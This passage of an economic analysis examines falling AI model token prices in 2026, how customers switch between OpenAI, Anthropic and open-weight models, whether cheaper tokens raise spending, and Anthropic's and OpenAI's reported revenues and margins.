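OpenAI lowered Sol's price in stages. In late August, it listed GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional price of $4 and $20. In September, it launched the successor, GPT-6 Sol, at half that, and it kept the price at $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol in November.

The price of the most expensive models fell more than the table suggests if the comparison starts with Claude Mythos Preview, which few customers could buy. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Fable 5 launched at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview cost more than $20 for input and $100 for output.

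Prices fell most for the smallest models, where open-weight rivals are closest. The Luna cut is the clearest case. In OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company announced on 30 July that Luna would cost 80% less and the mid-range Terra 20% less, while Sol's price stayed the same. OpenAI presented the cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers. It put numbers on two of those gains, a 20% lower cost of serving from rewritten low-level code and more than 15% higher efficiency in generating tokens. If the two are separate and both apply in full, the cost falls to:

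0.80 / 1.15 = about 0.70

That is a saving of 30%, far less than 80%. OpenAI may have made other savings that it didn't quantify, but better software should also have made Sol cheaper to run, and Sol's price didn't change that day. Most likely, Luna had launched three weeks earlier with a wide profit margin, and OpenAI gave up much of it. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Woolf points out that Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task.

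Anthropic also attributed its September price cut to lower costs. Woolf quotes it as saying that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that "its pricing reflects that". That may well be true, but a company with no serious rival could have kept the saving. Anthropic passed some of it on to customers the same day that OpenAI halved the price of Sol.

Anthropic and OpenAI charged the same headline prices for their top models. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart in September, both at $10 and $50, and their November successors both cost $8 and $40. Bertrand competition would produce matching prices, but so would each company watching the other and wanting to avoid a price war. The two cases differ only in how far prices are above cost, which a price list doesn't show. Cache reads are priced differently, at 20 cents per million tokens on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and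 40 cents on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the agent job would cost $3.24 with Anthropic's model and $4.41 with OpenAI's.

Both companies also charge more for speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 costs twice the normal rate. OpenAI charges 40% less than the standard price for GPT-6.2 Astra if the customer can wait eight hours, and its lowest rate is half the standard price. Its fastest service costs three times the standard price, rising to six times in March 2027. Input tokens for Astra therefore cost from $4 to $24 per million. Fast service costs more to provide, so not all of the difference is margin.

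The cost of a task can rise even when token prices stay constant. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* notes that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token rates.

### Indexes of what buyers pay

Two companies publish price indexes that reflect what customers actually buy, which list prices don't. Silicon Data averages token prices across a range of models, weighted by volume. Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense-management software to American businesses, divides what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic by the number of tokens they use. Phillips reported that by late October, Silicon Data's index had fallen 54% from its late-May peak of $2.07 per million tokens, and Ramp's had fallen 48% from its late-February peak of $1.22.

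These are falls in the average price paid, which can fall even if no seller cuts any price. Suppose customers buy half their tokens from a model that costs $2 per million and half from one that costs 20 cents. The average is $1.10. If they move to buying 30% from the expensive model and 70% from the cheap one, the average drops by a third:

0.3 × $2.00 + 0.7 × $0.20 = $0.74

Caching has the same effect. If new input costs $4 per million tokens and cache reads cost 20 cents, a customer whose input is 80% cached pays an average of 96 cents per million. If longer agent sessions raise the cached share to 95%, the average falls to 39 cents, although the bill for each session has probably gone up. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that longer sessions were raising the cached share, and that this explained part of the fall.

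Silicon Data's index falls when customers leave closed models for cheaper open-weight ones. Ramp's index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so that switch can't lower it directly, but a switch from Fable to Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced line, can lower it. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that frontier models' share of usage among Ramp's customers fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, said that companies were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff.

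Data from Vercel, a web-hosting company, give some evidence of how much of the fall comes from the mix. Vercel runs a gateway through which software developers can send requests to many companies' models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token on the gateway fell by 23.2% in August. The median fall was only 7.6% for established heavy users, meaning teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both July and August. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the mix precisely, because one figure is an average over all tokens and the other is a median of teams, but it suggests that the typical established heavy user saved much less than the 23.2% average implies.

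Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that price reductions with new model versions and discounts in customers' contracts together lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 5% of second-quarter revenue, but Ramp found that Anthropic's average price fell by 22% between the start of August and early September alone. Most of the difference is probably due to customers moving to cheaper models and using the cache more. Over a full quarter, the cuts would also lower revenue by more than $600 million, since Fable 5.1's cheaper cache reads arrived on 1 September and Opus 5.5 only on 22 September.

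### Where the customers went

Changing models is technically easy for a developer. Woolf says it takes only a toggle in a coding tool or a different model name in a request. Woolf also finds the leading models hard to tell apart in use except by subjective impressions. Kharazian told Phillips that spending on models was "not particularly sticky" and that billions of dollars could move between providers after a release.

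Many businesses already have accounts with more than one provider. In Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic in October, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for AI from anyone. The overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers must therefore be at least:

44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%

At least half of the businesses that pay for AI pay both companies, so they can switch between them without signing a new contract. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 6.3% of Ramp's businesses as customers, up from 4.1% a month earlier. That growth would be hard to achieve if customers were locked in.

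Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, also found in OpenRouter's data that applications commonly used several models at once. This could mean that the models are interchangeable, or that each is better at something. Fradkin leaned towards the second explanation, partly because some new models mostly drew use away from competing models, while others mostly added new use.

Vercel's figures are the most striking evidence for substitution. Open-weight models handled 13% of the tokens that passed through its gateway in April and 56% in August. They took only 14% of the spending, however, which means that an open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one:

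(14 / 56) / (86 / 44) = about 0.13

Vercel's customers aren't typical, because they are developers who have chosen a service built to make switching easy. A few products that process a lot of text can also account for most of the tokens counted. Roytburg reports that only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. This is a share of firms rather than tokens, and it may miss businesses that run an open model on their own machines or through a large cloud provider. Still, most American companies evidently haven't followed Vercel's developers.

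The same gateway data show customers switching to cheaper models from the same supplier. Fable 5's share of spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, after Anthropic released Opus 5 at half the price. Nine out of ten teams using Fable 5 cut back, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Anthropic received 64% of all spending on the gateway in August and at least 61% in every month since December. It charges far more than its rivals, and would struggle to hold that share if its models were true commodities.

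A seller can keep a customer and still lose revenue. A team that moves from Fable 5 to Opus 5 and uses the same number of tokens pays Anthropic half as much. Anthropic may earn a better margin on the smaller model, or it may have had to offer that model to stop the team from going to OpenAI. The gateway figures are consistent with either explanation.

Buyers evidently did not regard Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as interchangeable when the two went on sale two days apart in September at the same token prices. In Astra's first 12 days, it took 7.7% of the gateway's spending while Fable 5.1 took 3.7%, and twice as many teams used Astra. Had buyers seen no difference, they should have preferred Fable 5.1 for agents, because its cache reads cost a quarter as much as Astra's. The difference they saw was not necessarily in the quality of the answers. By default, Anthropic stores what customers send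 to its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among the reasons for the company's weaker third quarter.

Mowshowitz's other main reason why Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI is quality. He says users disliked several of the Opus releases before 5.5, and that Astra was impressive. If he is right, customers switch quickly, but they switch to the model they think is better, as buyers do in Shaked and Sutton's market.

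### Whether cheaper tokens increase spending

Developers can tolerate falling prices if customers buy enough extra tokens. People in the industry usually call this the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, an English economist, argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheap steam power. In the AI version, computing power corresponds to coal, and tokens correspond to the work the engines did.

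Rising token use is therefore not enough to establish the effect, since people buy more of almost anything when it gets cheaper. What matters to a developer is whether they buy enough more. If a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about e%, where e is the price elasticity, then:

new spending / old spending = (new price / old price)^(1 − e)

When the price halves, spending falls to 71% of its old level if the price elasticity of demand (e) is 0.5, stays the same if e is 1, and rises to 141% if e is 1.5. With Luna's 80% price cut, revenue would stay the same only if customers used five times as many tokens.

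Ramp's figures for the autumn of 2026 are close to the middle case. Kharazian told Phillips that in August and September, for the first time, token use went up while spending on tokens stayed flat. In October total AI spending rose by 1.65% to a new peak, while the average price per million tokens fell by 21% over the month. If the two figures cover the same purchases, token use grew by:

1.0165 / 0.79 = 1.29, or 29%

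That corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.07. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) also estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, and concluded that there was limited room for a Jevons effect. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the October figure isn't a proper estimate. Models improved that month, which would have raised demand at any price, and part of the fall in the average price came from caching and changes in the mix.

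Other data are more encouraging for sellers. Woolf reports that by October the cost per token on Vercel's gateway had fallen to 43.3% of its April level, while total spending had increased. Vercel's business may have been growing, so the extra spending could have come from new customers as much as from existing ones buying more.

A convincing test of the Jevons effect would compare similar models, some with price cuts and some without, and follow the same customers before and after the cuts. The effect would be real if spending rose on the models that got cheaper and customers didn't just shift it from the others. A good place to start would be 30 July, when Luna's price fell by 80%, Terra's fell by 20% and Sol's didn't change, but nobody has published that comparison.

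Stevens and Kharazian (2026) report in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does, and that the weekend share isn't rising. Unsupervised agents would presumably keep working through the weekend, so the drop hints that use still depends on people. As long as a person has to start the work and check it, working hours limit how much cheaper tokens can increase use.

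Spending is also concentrated. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee, while the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200. Engineering teams made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Their spending had fallen since the summer, while customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian expects support teams to choose fast, cheap models over the ones with the highest margins. If so, the new demand will add less to model developers' profits than demand from programmers did.

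Ramp's monthly figures may not be comparable with one another. Roytburg put spending by the top 1% of firms at about $7,200 per employee in August, and Kharazian's October figure for them is 9% higher than September's. Together, these figures imply that the top 1% spent 30% more in September than in August. But those firms account for most of the spending, and Ramp found that total spending was flat in September. Ramp probably changed its sample or method between the two estimates.

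### What the sellers earn

Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time in the autumn of 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus is meant to attract investors, but the law punishes false statements in a prospectus, so it is better evidence than a press release.

| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
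| Growth on previous quarter | – | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | – | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's 47% growth can be consistent with the flat spending in Ramp's data. If Anthropic's revenue grew at a steady monthly rate through the first half of the year, it had reached about $5.0 billion a month by June. Three months at a constant $5.65 billion would produce the third-quarter figure. Revenue could therefore have nearly levelled off by August and still have grown 47% for the quarter. Anthropic also sells to many customers who don't use Ramp.

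Whether models are commodities depends on how close their prices are to the cost of serving them. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) compares the company's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion with the $5.6 billion it spent on computing. At the end of 2025 Anthropic took in about 67 cents for each dollar of computing, and by the second quarter it took in more than two dollars. Even if the whole $5.6 billion went to serving customers, Anthropic charged on average about twice what serving cost. If some of it paid for training, the markup was larger. Its prices were therefore far above the level that Bertrand's argument predicts.

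Anthropic's revenue exceeded its computing costs by about $2 billion a month, twelve times what the hypothetical $1 billion model needs. A leading developer also has to pay staff and spends much more than $1 billion on research, so training still isn't easy to pay for. But the surplus does mean that being matched within months hasn't stopped Anthropic from covering its costs.

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching charitable donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Customers refusing to pay had little to do with it. Without the donations, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its much larger net losses are mostly due to accounting.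 The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, of which $94 billion was an adjustment related to financing. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the amount it had to record as owing rose with the company's value.

The prospectus also reports that by September 2026, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much with Anthropic. Over the same year, the number paying $100,000 or more rose from 950 to 11,900. These figures rule out a mass departure, but they don't measure how freely customers switch. If a company raised its AI budget twentyfold and moved half of it to OpenAI, its spending with Anthropic would still rise tenfold.

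OpenAI looks much less profitable. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year before, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI charged less per token than Anthropic all year. Ramp put OpenAI's average price in September at 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic's at 90 cents. OpenAI also serves a huge number of people who use ChatGPT without paying, so low prices may explain only part of the loss. The two companies may adjust their figures differently.

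It is not yet clear that price cuts have increased OpenAI's revenue. In October, Tunguz credited aggressive price cuts with helping to bring that revenue to an annual rate of about $70 billion (*A Change in AI Strategy*, 2026). Axios then reported that this figure counted sales through partners in full, and that the rate was about $50 billion on OpenAI's usual basis (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). The rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune, though OpenAI describes its revenue as growing rapidly (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, 2026).

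### How long the premium can last

Tunguz, a venture capitalist, argues that AI models have become commodities, and advises developers to resell one another's models and compete on the software that customers see. OpenAI has already arranged with Baseten, a hosting company, to resell open-weight models. But Tunguz's figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover different periods. He compares a 50% rise in token use since July with a 41% fall in prices that, in Ramp's data, began in March. As an investor in start-ups, he also has an interest in the idea that profits will go to the companies that build on models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has the opposite interest, because his company sells the chips that produce tokens. He has said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year.

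Kharazian's figures fit a premium market better. Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% the month before. But this group includes Sol, which costs a quarter as much per token as Astra. On Vercel's gateway, the two most expensive new models, Astra and Fable 5.1, together accounted for about 11% of spending in early September, half the share Opus 5 had in August. Most buyers who pay for quality seem to choose models one step below the most expensive ones.

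Language models look like a commodity at the bottom of the market but not at the top, and the boundary is moving upwards. Luna's price fell by about 90% once open-weight models could do the same work. Sol's price fell by two thirds, and the top models' prices fell by a fifth. In Shaked and Sutton's terms, rivals had closed most of the quality gap with Luna but much less of the gap with the top models.

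A shortage of computing could also explain part of the premium. Anthropic was so short of it in the third quarter that it rented $5 billion worth at high prices. A company in that position gains little by undercutting OpenAI, since it couldn't serve the customers it won. Edgeworth's objection therefore applies, and Anthropic's wide margin may owe as much to the shortage as to the quality of Claude, though the price lists and accounts don't show how much each contributes.

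New data centres should help show whether buyers are paying high prices for quality or because computing is scarce, since they will end the shortage if supply grows faster than demand. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Seven of its largest contracts are worth $630 billion in total, and Tully calculates that 70% of that is non-cancellable. Once a developer has to pay for chips whether it uses them or not, serving another customer costs it very little, and almost any price is better than leaving the chips idle. If Anthropic and OpenAI both have spare capacity and still charge twice what it costs to serve their best models, buyers must be paying for quality.
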